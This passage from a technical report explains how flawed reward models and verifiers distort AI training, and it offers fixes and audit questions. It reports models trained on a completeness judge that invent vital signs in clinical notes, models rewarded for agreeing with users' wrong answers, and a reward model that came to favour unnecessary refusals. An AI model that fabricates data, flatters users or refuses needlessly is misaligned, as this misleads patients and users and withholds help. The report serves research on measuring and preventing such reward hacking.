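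The team tested this on clinical notes. A judge that rewarded completeness gave credit for vital signs even when the model had invented them. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs. After the team revised the judge using eight notes from the original model, training raised that share to 19.8%. When the eight notes came from envelope sampling instead, the share after training was 1.0%, and overall quality stayed about the same as before training. A language model labeled the notes in place of the physicians who would normally do so.

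In a second test, users stated a wrong answer to a trivia question and the judge rewarded agreement. The original model agreed 3.1% of the time. With 256 labels on its ordinary answers, the error rate after training was still above 33%, but with 256 labels from envelope sampling it was 2.1%. Dandapanthula and colleagues limited the output to two possible answers per question, which let them calculate the result of training exactly. Real answers vary far more, and the trial run requires extra computation. The audits described earlier address the same problem later, during training.

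### Repairing the preference model

Developers can also reduce a preference model's style biases directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer contained the feature behind a given bias, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The rejected answer was still the worse one, so a model trained on the new pairs learns that jargon doesn't make an answer good. The team used 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each bias.

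The reward models' average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Disagreement rose slightly for lists and sycophancy, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did, but those increases may be noise. Preference accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed, and fell by about 0.9% when the team treated length, jargon and vagueness together.

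In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted existing training pairs instead of writing new ones. They estimated how giving each of 74,508 pairs more weight would affect a 9-billion-parameter reward model's errors on RM-Bench. They then calculated weights that should lower errors on hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the richer style, and raise them on easy pairs. If a pair's weight was negative, they swapped its chosen and rejected answers. They then retrained the model with these changes. Their September 2026 results include a second version with separate targets for each subject.

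| Test | Before | One target for all subjects | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench, matched styles | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

The reward model became less sensitive to style but hardly better at telling right from wrong, since its accuracy when styles matched barely changed. On hard code pairs, accuracy stayed at 29%. With one target, accuracy also fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy pairs in which the model should prefer a full answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to the lower weight given to training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a longer answer.

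The team used RM-Bench to calculate the weights, so the gains on that benchmark may overstate the improvement elsewhere. Still, the trade-off could be worthwhile for a developer whose policy produces well-written but wrong answers. If well-written answers are usually right, the unrepaired model would do better.

### When nothing can check the answer

Some questions, such as what to advise a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses, have no answer key, test or practical search to check answers against. A preference model can still rank the answers, but the developer should label its scores "predicted approval" wherever they appear, including in internal dashboards. A score of 73% estimates the chance that readers prefer an answer, which may differ from the chance that it is right.

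Experts should then check a random sample of answers without seeing the scores. If they find 20 errors in 100 answers, the developer can report an error rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 28%. If the system returns only the highest-scoring answers, the sample should come from those. Experts should be able to mark an answer as undecided, and the report should count those answers separately.

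A random sample measures how often the system is wrong now. It won't reliably find a rare fault that later training could spread, so a developer who plans to train on the score needs a separate search for such faults. Answers from that search shouldn't count towards the error rate, because the search deliberately looks for bad ones.

### Checking a claim that an output was verified

A supplier who says that software "verified" an answer may mean anything from a formal proof to a high score from a preference model. These questions help a reader find out what the supplier means.

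1. What were the labels? An answer key, a test suite and an expert's verdict are evidence of correctness. Votes are evidence of approval. If another language model supplied the labels, ask how many of them people checked. If the supplier can't say where the labels came from, treat the score as predicted approval.

2. Which part of the output did the scorer check, and did it have the documents or data needed to decide?

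3. On whose answers did the developers test the scorer? AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers in the test with artificial errors described earlier, but 18.1% to 46.4% of those in Tao and colleagues' test, depending on the threshold. The test should use answers from the current model to the kind of question that the buyer will ask.

4. What was the false positive rate on hard items, and how many of those answers were right to begin with? The fewer that were right, the less an acceptance means, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same.

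5. What happened to answers that the scorer rejected or couldn't process? A supplier who leaves them out can report a high success rate on whatever remains.

6. Did anyone later optimise against the scorer, either by training on it or by using it to pick the best of many answers? If so, its earlier error rates may no longer hold. Ask for a fresh check, by experts or by a verifier that played no part in the optimisation, on a random sample of the answers it now accepts.
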